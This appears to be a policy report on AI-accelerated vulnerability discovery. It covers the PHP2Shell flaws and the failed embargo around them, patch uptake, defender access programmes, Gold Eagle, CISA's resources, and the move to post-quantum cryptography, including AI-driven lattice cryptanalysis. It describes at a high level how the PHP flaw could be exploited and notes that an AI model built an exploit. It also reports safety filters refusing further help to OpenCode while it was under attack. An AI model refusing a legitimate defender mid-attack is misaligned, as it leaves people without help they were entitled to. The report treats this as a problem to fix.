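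Protection is worth 20 to a firm if its neighbour is protected, but only 10 if its neighbour is not, because half the time an attack would get in through the neighbour anyway. If protection costs less than 10, each firm buys it whatever the other does. If it costs between 10 and 20, each firm buys it only if the other does, so they may end up with both buying it or neither buying it. If it costs more than 20, neither firm buys it, although both would be better off if they both bought it at any price up to 60.

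Economists call that last situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, and many use "coordination problem" only for cases with two or more stable outcomes. The difference matters because each firm will keep a promise to protect itself at a cost of 15 if it believes the other will too, but would gain by breaking the promise at a cost of 25.

A 0.5 chance of contagion is high compared with a 0.2 chance of a direct breach. It fits a neighbour, such as a supplier with remote access to its customers' networks, that attackers use mainly to reach other firms. If an attack must breach the neighbour before it can spread, the chance of contagion cannot exceed 0.2. If half of those breaches spread, the chance is 0.1. Protection is then worth 18 even to a firm with an unprotected neighbour, so both firms buy it at 15.

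The trap returns when a firm has more neighbours. If a firm has *k* unprotected neighbours, each with a 0.1 chance of passing on an attack, its own protection is worth 20 × 0.9^*k*, which is 14.6 with three neighbours and 2.7 with 19. Kunreuther and Heal proved that in such a network this value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

### Which remedy suits which obstacle

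| Obstacle | Remedies that suit it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to others | Subsidy or liability; central provision if one effort is enough | Officials or courts have to estimate the benefit or trace the harm |
| Protection is only as good as the weakest member | Mandate, with help for members who cannot comply; a single insurer | One exception can undo the rest |
| Everyone waits for others to move first | Shared deadline | Needs a penalty if protection costs more than it is worth to each member |
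| Warnings inform attackers | Confidential warning with an end date | Leaks |
| Lack of money or skill | Money, staff or central provision | Cost to taxpayers or wealthier members |

In the two-firm game, a subsidy of just over 5 would make protection worth buying at a price of 15, even for a firm whose neighbour is unprotected. A fine of the same size for staying unprotected would also work, and if it did, no firm would have to pay it. A government might need to subsidise only one firm, because the other would then buy protection without help. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when a few firms in an unequal group can, by protecting themselves early, lead the rest to do the same.

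A shared deadline could be even cheaper. If each firm believes that the other will be protected by 1 March, it will pay 15 for protection to avoid an expected loss of 20. If protection cost 25 instead, firms would need to face a penalty of more than 5 for missing the deadline. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could set such rules and let its members refuse to do business with firms that break them.

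Some technologies need no deadline because they help their first users. Anderson and Moore explain that SSH and IPsec, two methods of securing connections between computers, spread one firm at a time because each firm could use them inside its own network. New cryptographic standards are harder to introduce when both ends of a connection have to change.

For best-shot tasks, central provision makes more sense than a subsidy for everyone. A government that wanted someone to find a flaw in PHP could pay one capable team instead of giving money to thousands of website owners. For weakest-link tasks, a subsidy that persuades 19 of 20 operators may still leave the whole network open, which is an argument for a mandate. The same argument applies to screening DNA orders, because a customer can try another seller if one refuses.

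In the two-firm game, making an unprotected firm pay for harm to its neighbour would add a risk of 50 to its own expected loss of 20, so it would buy protection at any cost below 70. But to hold the firm liable, the neighbour would have to prove where the attack came from. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the suitcase bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and an intruder's route through several networks can be just as hard to trace.

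Varian found a further problem in weakest-link systems when firms are under *strict liability*, meaning they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. A firm that expects full compensation from its neighbour has no reason to protect itself, so it becomes the weakest link. Varian recommends a *negligence rule*, under which a court sets a standard of care and only firms that fall below it have to pay.

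Insurance works better when one insurer covers everyone. If each firm has its own insurer and its neighbour is unprotected, the insurer saves only 10 when the firm buys protection, so it will not cut the premium by enough to cover the cost of 15. An insurer that covers both firms can require both to buy protection and cut each premium by 20. But a flaw in software that all its customers use could cost that insurer an enormous sum at once, which helps explain why Anderson and Moore found the cyber-insurance market underdeveloped in 2006.

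Insurers also need to know whether their customers are protected. Brookings' *Interdependent security implications for homeland security policy and other areas* recommends combining regulation and insurance with third-party inspections.

A confidential warning lets a software maker prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, but keeping the secret is itself a weakest-link task. If 50 organisations receive a warning and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. In the PHP case, Calif accidentally released a video a day before the patch.

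A maker that faces no publicity may also delay fixing a flaw. Research cited by Anderson and Moore found that public disclosure led makers to fix flaws sooner. It also found that attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. A confidential warning should therefore include a date after which the finder may publish the flaw.

Fines and deadlines do little for defenders who lack money or skill. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue. A team that can fix 50 flaws a month can handle 40 new ones, but if AI tools start finding 100, the backlog grows by 50 every month. Paying for more discovery is a good remedy for a best-shot problem, but here it could make the backlog worse unless someone also pays for repairs. The paper recommends increasing the capacity for repair, exposing fewer systems to attack and connecting systems less closely. Looser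 connections would also help in the two-firm game, where cutting the chance of contagion from 0.5 to 0.1 was enough to make both firms buy protection.

### Would mandates make things better?

A government can tell defenders which flaws to fix first, which weakens the objection that it would make them work on the wrong ones. In June, CISA (2026) revised its rules to tell federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. Agencies now rank flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would allow. The worst cases have a three-day deadline, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026).

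Sistany argues that the first three criteria mostly estimate how likely outsiders are to find a flaw, and that AI is making those estimates out of date. A deep flaw in a system that is not exposed gets the lowest priority, and attackers can read the criteria too. Sistany still thinks CISA was right to set priorities, since agencies cannot fix everything. A private firm must also set priorities, and it has less reason than a government to consider harm to others. Officials may make mistakes, so they should be able to revise the rules quickly, but that risk is a weak argument for leaving every firm to decide alone.

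Mandates can also produce paperwork instead of repairs. Suppose a regulator judges a company by the share of known flaws it fixes before releasing a product. A company that finds 100 flaws and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it searches less thoroughly, finds 70 and fixes the same 60, its score rises to 86%, although its customers are no safer. Sistany therefore wants companies to report both their score and how they searched.

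Regulators tend to base duties on events they can see. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in a product. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that they find and decide not to fix, and the Act does not require them to repair flaws until December 2027.

CISA can go further with federal agencies because their systems automatically report flaws to a dashboard it can see. An agency cannot easily hide flaws by looking for them less, and the time allowed for fixing a flaw can start before anyone has exploited it. The older rules set no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Purchasing rules may have more force. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US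 government, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026, so a supplier that ignores them could lose government customers. A mandate is most likely to lead to repairs if outsiders can check the result, for example by seeing which version of a program a server runs.

Markets reward security when customers can recognise it, but customers usually cannot tell secure software from insecure software. This weakens another argument made by opponents of mandates, that markets already reward security. Anderson and Moore compare the problem to a used-car market in which good cars are worth $2,000 and bad ones $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will not pay $2,000 for any car, so owners of good cars stop selling and the price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, a software maker that spends more on security may be unable to charge more for it.

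Security also depends on who pays when it fails. American banks generally had to refund customers for card fraud unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could often blame the customer. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had become careless.

Large buyers could improve the market by asking makers what share of known flaws they fixed before release, which Sistany says no maker publishes. But better information would not remove every obstacle. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, both firms know every cost and probability, and they can still lose 60 each when they could have paid 15.

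## Repairing the software flaws that AI models find

In the summer of 2026, Calif's researchers found an exploitable flaw in PHP 12 days after they started looking. The people who maintain PHP's code released a repair 71 days later. After another 29 days, more than half of the affected servers still did not have it. AI helped with the search, but most of the delay came afterwards, in work that AI companies mostly do not control.

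### From discovery to installation

Anyone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July, at the PHP Foundation's request, and found the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with finding both PHP2Shell flaws independently, so criminals with similar tools might have found them too.

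The finder and the maintainer then have to *validate* the flaw by confirming that it is real and working out what an attacker could do with it. PHP limits how much memory each request can use, and when a request exceeds the limit, PHP stops processing it and runs its clean-up code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that if PHP is halfway through building a piece of data when this happens, the clean-up code treats the data as complete. An attacker who sends exactly the right request can use this mistake to run commands on the server. PHP's official *News Archive* (2026) describes the other flaw, in which PHP keeps using data from one request after freeing the memory that held it, so a later request may pick up the wrong contents.

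A weakness that seemed too complex to exploit in 2024 became urgent once Calif built a working exploit with an unreleased OpenAI model, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*.

AI also produces many reports that someone has to check and reject. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that many reported flaws are not real or are in software never exposed to the internet. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme for open-source software, a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This saves maintainers time, but the number of available engineers limits how many real flaws reach them.

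The person who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainer in private, and they agree when to publish it. This is called *coordinated disclosure*. Until publication, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an *embargo*, a promise to keep it secret. AI models do little to help people keep secrets, and they make leaks more dangerous. Daniel said that demonstration code used to appear after a month or two and criminals would start using it a month or two later, but that this now takes hours or days.

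Only the maintainer can release an official patch. A model can quickly draft one, but people still have to judge whether the change would break other programs. PHP's maintainers had argued over competing fixes since 2024, partly because they wanted to keep PHP compatible with third-party extensions. The repair also required major changes to PHP's engine. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It called the delay a structural failure and blamed a lack of resources and how its security team made decisions, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). The Foundation had begun to address this before Calif's discovery. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team in May, with a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security.

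Most administrators get PHP through a Linux distributor, a web-hosting company or the maker of a product that contains it, such as a firewall, and each of these suppliers has to prepare and test its own version. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that PHP's makers no longer supported, so there was no official patch for them. Some distributors adapted the fix to old versions. Website owners without such a distributor had to move to a newer version, which might not run their old website.

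Companies that filter web traffic can protect customers who have not patched. The Vanguard USA reports that Cloudflare automatically switched on a filter about nine hours before the flaws became public, even for customers on its free plan. But a filter is less reliable than a patch, and PHP2Shell is hard to filter because an attack contains no fixed text to look for.

Finally, each server's operator has to install the patch and check that everything still works. A model may help a technician with this, but the operator has to employ the technician and let her interrupt the service.

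### How the embargo failed

The companies involved tried to keep the PHP flaws secret until everyone could patch at once, and they almost succeeded, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026). The times on 20 and 21 October in this table are in UTC and come from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported by Mynavi News in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

| Date | Event |
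|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the patch a day early, on 21 October instead of 22 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit |
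| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of PHP's official release |

One of the people who spread the numbers was a self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same.

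The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard more harshly. Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch in advance so that it could prepare. By publishing more than six hours early, it let attackers study the fix while most users could not yet install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, responded that he had consulted other researchers, released the fix to everyone, not just customers, and told the group immediately. His decision would be easier to defend if attackers already had what they needed to exploit the flaw.

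Some people were looking for vulnerable servers by then. Fastly's *Finding the Needles in a 250,000 Request Haystack* reports that a scanning tool named after PHP2Shell first appeared in its records at 03:59 on 21 October, almost four hours before Chainguard's release. But scanning for a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, and about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from such tools was labelled as defensive by its senders. Amazon does not know how the attacker behind the attempt on 17 October, days before any known leak, learned of the flaws.

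The embargo was not legally binding. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for who may share what, works only because participants choose to follow it. The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is exclusion from the next one, which does not deter someone who never agreed to the embargo. A smaller group would leak less often, but more distributors would then have to start preparing patches only after attackers knew about the flaw.

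### How quickly owners installed the patch

About six days after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services that reported a repaired version and 32.5 million that reported a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About 26% had been repaired. Updates surged on 22 and 23 October and then fell sharply.

More than half of the services were still vulnerable on 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). If owners had kept patching at the average speed of those six days, repairing half of the remaining services every two weeks, only about 24% would have been vulnerable by then. The earlier head-start calculation assumed a steady rate of repair, which was too optimistic in this case. Organisations with automatic updates or attentive staff patched quickly, and many of the rest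 may never patch.

The Censys figures are rough. More than 60 million other services did not report a version. Some Linux distributors repair a flaw without changing the version number, so Censys wrongly counts their users as vulnerable. Censys also counts services rather than machines, and one machine may run several. This is partly why its total is so much higher than the five million internet addresses that VirusTotal found. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said that outside scans misled some technicians into thinking they were safe and others into thinking they were not. An official checking whether organisations had obeyed an order to patch would face the same problem.

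Within days of the October release, PHP's developers advised users to turn off a feature that, with an unusual combination of settings, might let attackers in. They scheduled the fix for 19 November, along with patches for other flaws that they rated critical.

### Shutdowns and break-ins

The NSA and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested taking websites offline if they could not be patched at once. Mint reports that Canada, the United Kingdom and at least seven other countries took government websites down. The website of London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia were also taken offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some internet services, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees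 millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

Reports of successful attacks grew slowly, even after CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that attackers had used PHP2Shell to break into a European government, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. In mid-November, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls with administration pages open to the internet. By 19 November, Cybernews had reported that suspected Chinese hackers had breached a network affiliated with the US government, and that the security company Dream had found dozens of compromised firewalls.

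Because there were few break-ins, some experts think the alarm was exaggerated, though the shutdowns and patches may have prevented many others. These precautions cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the servers were still unpatched a month later. The flaws were also hard to exploit, because an attacker had to know exactly which build of PHP a server ran and get past a defence that places programs at random positions in memory. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), said that most of the public exploits did not work reliably on real systems, but he expected them to improve.

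On 21 October, officials had to decide whether to take websites offline without knowing any of this. They knew that experts could make an exploit work, that a video of it was circulating and that millions of servers were exposed. Taking a website offline for a day was a reasonable precaution if it held sensitive data and its users could wait. It was less clearly right for sites that people needed urgently, such as the one with Australia's security advice.

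Operators also had to decide whether to test the patch first. Daniel said that most large businesses used to accept almost no risk of breaking their systems, so they tested every patch at length. In an invented example, an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and a week of testing adds a 0.1% chance of an attack that costs $50 million. The expected cost is $10,000 for installing the patch immediately and $50,000 for waiting. If an outage would cost $10 million, the expected cost of installing immediately rises to $100,000, and testing makes more sense. A bank and a hospital might therefore reasonably respond to the same flaw at different speeds.

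### The outages in November

Urgent patching can cause failures. In November, an internal communications system at the NSA went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that the agency had been installing patches for a vulnerability announced the previous month, which researchers had found with a lot of help from AI, according to Mother Jones. This description fits PHP2Shell but could also fit another flaw, since so many became known that month that security workers called it "Black October".

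Around the same time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft had failures that led to cancelled flights and disrupted banking and email. Clayton and many others suspected a common cause. Senator Mark Warner also linked the outages to the pressure to patch many systems at once. But the organisations gave other explanations. The FAA blamed excessive data from routers in Texas and Arkansas, though it had not found the underlying cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware and said the failure was not a cyber problem. Microsoft blamed an earlier upgrade to its network and said that neither AI nor a cyberattack was involved.

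The timing of the outages is weak evidence that they were connected to AI-discovered flaws, because large computer systems often fail. The NSA outage was the only one that an official who would know had publicly tied to such flaws. Even so, the FAA's explanation is incomplete, and an organisation might prefer not to admit that a rushed patch had gone wrong.

### Early access for defenders

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by letting some of them use powerful models before others, or with fewer restrictions. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important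 software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In return, it expected partners to share what they learned.

**Trusted Access for Cyber**, which OpenAI started in February 2026, is open to many more people. Individuals can apply by proving their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI's models refuse fewer security requests from approved users, but OpenAI still forbids uses such as stealing data or testing a system without permission. In June, OpenAI improved its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber and gave more governments and institutions trusted access, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*.

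**Daybreak** is OpenAI's programme for defenders and includes Patch the Planet. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the public bodies that can use the company's cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to look for flaws in civilian infrastructure.

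SANS's *SEC595* notes Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. When Glasswing launched, more than 99% were still unpatched, partly because Anthropic had only recently reported them. That share will have fallen since. Results from other programmes and users vary widely.

| Programme or user | Flaws found | Repairs |
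|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, when Glasswing launched | Thousands | Fewer than 1% |
| Mozilla, using Mythos | At least 271 | 271 |
| Patch the Planet, first five days | Hundreds of issues | Dozens of patches |
| ENISA, using OpenAI's models | 4 | 4 |
| Poland's CERT Polska, using OpenAI's models | 6 | Maker released fixes |

Mozilla probably did so well because it found the flaws in its own browser, which its engineers could repair. In its first five days, Patch the Planet covered 19 projects with different maintainers, who had little time to respond. The European successes are encouraging but small, and AI companies are more likely to publicise cases that went well. A repair in the table means only that a patch exists, and millions of servers were still vulnerable after the PHP patch.

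False reports may be less of a problem when skilled people run the search. ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That rate may not apply to findings that maintainers did not assess, or to reports from amateurs who send a model's output straight to a maintainer.

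### Who is left out

Early access to a model that finds flaws mostly helps organisations that write software or employ security experts. A rural hospital or small water company usually buys its software and may not be allowed to see the code, so it cannot do much with the model. It benefits more if the software's maker has access and sends it a patch that is easy to install.

Even so, these organisations could use a model to check their settings, look for signs of an intruder or work out which patches matter. Executive Order 14409 told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for organisations with few security resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.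 A smaller subsidy might protect more hospitals if it also paid for technicians.

An organisation that has not applied in advance for trusted access to a model may be refused help while it is under attack. OpenCode, which makes a popular coding tool, was attacked continuously for 48 hours in October. It used frontier models to defend itself until their safety filters blocked further help. During the attack, OpenAI happened to accept an application for trusted access that OpenCode had submitted earlier.

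In the Mint article, Yale law students Dagher and Xiao propose an emergency service so that victims of cyberattacks don't have to rely on luck. Victims could call the government and get monitored access for a limited time, such as 72 hours, to models without the usual restrictions. They argue that CISA could check callers' identities because it already knows many likely victims. Nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations use its free scanning service, and it has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022. That is about three warnings a day, so the number of requests might be manageable at first.

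Criminals would have a strong incentive to abuse the service. Dagher and Xiao say the law against lying to a federal agency should deter impostors, but it is unlikely to worry a gang in another country. An intruder who controls a hospital's email could also ask for access in the hospital's name, so CISA would need to call back on a number it already had. The AI company could also limit the model to the hospital's own systems. Even with these checks, 72 hours of access may come too late if the intruder has already copied patients' records. It might be better to approve hospitals in advance and lift the restrictions only during an attack, so that nobody has to verify a hospital's identity in a crisis.

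### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

- coordinate searches for flaws, so that different teams do not duplicate or obstruct each other's work;
- find flaws and confirm that they are real;
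- decide which repairs are most urgent, and coordinate the repairs and the distribution of patches.

The White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the initiative brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with open-source groups and infrastructure companies, which the government did not name. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

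In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their view seems fair. A shared list could stop several companies from reporting the same flaw to one maintainer, but Gold Eagle cannot make the maintainer work faster or force a hospital to install the patch.

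Collecting flaws in one place is also risky, because a thief who stole a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws could attack almost anyone. The NSA, which helps with Gold Eagle, could use the same list for spying, and the order does not say whether it may. Companies may hesitate to submit their worst flaws until the government clarifies this.

There seem to be no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped repair. According to MeriTalk, Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, said in late October that it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them. Coordinating the response to the PHP flaws would have been a good test of Gold Eagle. OpenAI said it had worked with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA. MeriTalk's account of the response does not mention Gold Eagle, though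 it may have been involved through CISA.

### Can most flaws be ignored?

Gazlay also told the audience that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He gives priority to exposed systems and flaws that attackers already exploit, as CISA's rules for federal agencies do. Daniel's figures support this approach. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of known flaws, and Daniel sees no sign that the share is rising. Gazlay added that many intruders still use familiar methods that do not depend on newly discovered flaws.

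Sorting flaws by whether attackers would exploit them would save an enormous amount of work, but it could still leave far too many to repair at once. Suppose Gold Eagle received 300,000 genuine flaws and attackers would exploit 5% of them, or 15,000. If its sorting system correctly flagged 95% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would pass on 14,250 dangerous flaws and 28,500 harmless ones, and miss 750 dangerous ones.

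Flaws that are harmless now are a harder problem, because they can become dangerous. Gazlay said that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code. PHP's maintainers had likewise seen no way to exploit the weakness they found in 2024. Agencies should therefore recheck their old lists of flaws whenever a much stronger model appears. AI could do this repetitive work well, because a model can try thousands of old flaws.

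Gazlay also recommends that agencies keep full lists of their equipment and ask suppliers which components their products contain. Organisations with such lists could quickly find out whether their firewalls contained PHP, while the others had to search for it at the same time as attackers.

### CISA's staff and the information-sharing law

CISA has a part in almost all of these plans. It is supposed to support Gold Eagle, set deadlines for federal agencies, warn victims, and help hospitals and utilities get better tools. It has lost more than 1,000 employees since January 2025, from a staff of somewhat more than 3,000. In spring 2026 the administration proposed cutting its programmes by another $700 million. Congress must decide on the agency's funding in December, when its current appropriations expire. At a House hearing in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not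 directly answer when asked whether the staff cuts had been a mistake.

AI may let CISA sort reports with fewer people, but it is a poor substitute for officials who know whom to call at a power company and have earned enough trust that the company will tell them about a break-in. Even if Congress restores CISA's funding, new staff will need time to build those relationships.

The **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015**, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats, including security vulnerabilities, is also due to lapse in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share this information with the government or each other, if they follow its rules. They must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The Act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, which otherwise limits cooperation between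 competitors, and the shared information from public-records requests.

The Act does not require anyone to share information, so companies could keep sharing without it. But their lawyers would probably want to review more disclosures first, and a two-day review is a serious delay when exploits appear within hours. The antitrust exemption matters for efforts like the PHP response, in which OpenAI worked with Wiz, whose owner, Google, is one of OpenAI's main competitors. Gold Eagle would also be less effective, because it depends on companies volunteering what they know.

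The Act has lapsed once, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, after Congress failed to renew it before a government shutdown. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had opposed renewing it unchanged because he wanted limits on CISA's involvement with online speech. Congress has since extended it for short periods. If it lapses again, companies will keep their protection for information they shared beforehand, but not for anything they share afterwards.

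## Replacing cryptography before it is broken

When a cryptographic method relies on a mathematical problem that turns out to be easier than people thought, everyone who uses the method has to change to another one. A software patch that corrects mistakes cannot help, because the program is working as intended. In December 2026, US officials warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and urged organisations to replace it sooner than planned.

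### What public-key cryptography protects

When someone logs in to her bank, her browser and the bank's server need a secret key to scramble their messages. They may never have communicated before, and anyone along the route could be listening. *Public-key cryptography* solves this with pairs of keys, one public and one private. One use, *key establishment*, lets the browser and the server agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The other, *digital signatures*, lets the browser check that it is talking to the bank, and lets a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. Cloudflare's *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that a connection needs both because, without signatures, an attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the customer and another with the bank, and read everything.

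Both jobs depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding a very large number's two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and smaller keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently, but nobody has yet built one large enough. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. In 2024 NIST published one standard for key establishment, ML-KEM, and two for signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

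An attacker can record encrypted messages today and wait for a way to read them, which security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. Under a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation adds the years its data must stay secret to the years it needs to replace its cryptography. If the total exceeds the time until an attack becomes practical, the organisation is already late. Suppose that in 2026 a hospital needs five years to replace its cryptography, and its records must stay private for 25 years. The records are safe only if no attack becomes practical before 2056. If an attack becomes practical in 2041, someone who recorded the hospital's traffic in 2026 can read records that should have stayed private until 2051.

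Unlike key establishment, a signature scheme is open to attack only while people still trust it. Replacing key establishment is therefore more urgent when the threat is a future quantum computer. An attack that worked on today's computers would make replacing signatures urgent as well.

### Why replacement takes years

Both ends of a connection have to support the new method. A browser sends the server a list of methods, and the server picks one that it also supports. If they share no post-quantum method, they use an older one or fail to connect. A bank that has upgraded its servers therefore cannot protect a customer from quantum attacks if the customer's phone supports only the old methods.

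Even two post-quantum methods may not work together. Google's Chrome browser first used Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Switches to ML-KEM for Post-Quantum Cryptography Defense* (2024) reports that NIST's final version was incompatible with Kyber, so Chrome switched. Servers that supported only Kyber then had to change too. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports a further obstacle for older servers, which is that the standard ways of combining post-quantum and conventional key establishment work only with version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

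The new methods also send more data. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM, compared with 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). Engineers have to make sure that networks and devices can handle the larger messages.

Many organisations do not know where all their cryptography is. Applications and devices often contain their own copies, and each copy needs a separate update. Some hardware cannot be updated. In 2024 a researcher found a flaw that could expose private keys in older YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in. The maker had deliberately designed their internal software so that it could not be updated, so the only remedy was to replace the devices.

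The web has moved fastest because a few companies control much of it. In March 2025, over 35% of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used post-quantum encryption. By December 2026, 73% of browser connections used it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). But those connections still used older signatures to prove the website's identity. Outside the web, software makers and operators may each wait for the other to move first.

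### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering but that no deployed system depended on. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model worked for about 60 hours. It cut the estimated work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but CyberScoop reports that restoring HAWK's security would have meant doubling its key sizes, which removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (qtonicquantum) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication.

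On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models. They concern *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems of this kind, using *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make the two schemes faster. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than earlier algorithms, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

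An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose an old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). The new attack is far faster on a key of size 4,096, where it takes 2¹⁷²⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but far slower on a key of size 256, where it takes 2⁵¹² instead of 2²⁵⁶.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 outside researchers, concluded that the attack "falls far short" of compromising NIST's standards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate that breaking today's keys this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the number of quantum bits required is about that large. Nobody could meet either requirement, but the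 group expected improvements to the attack.

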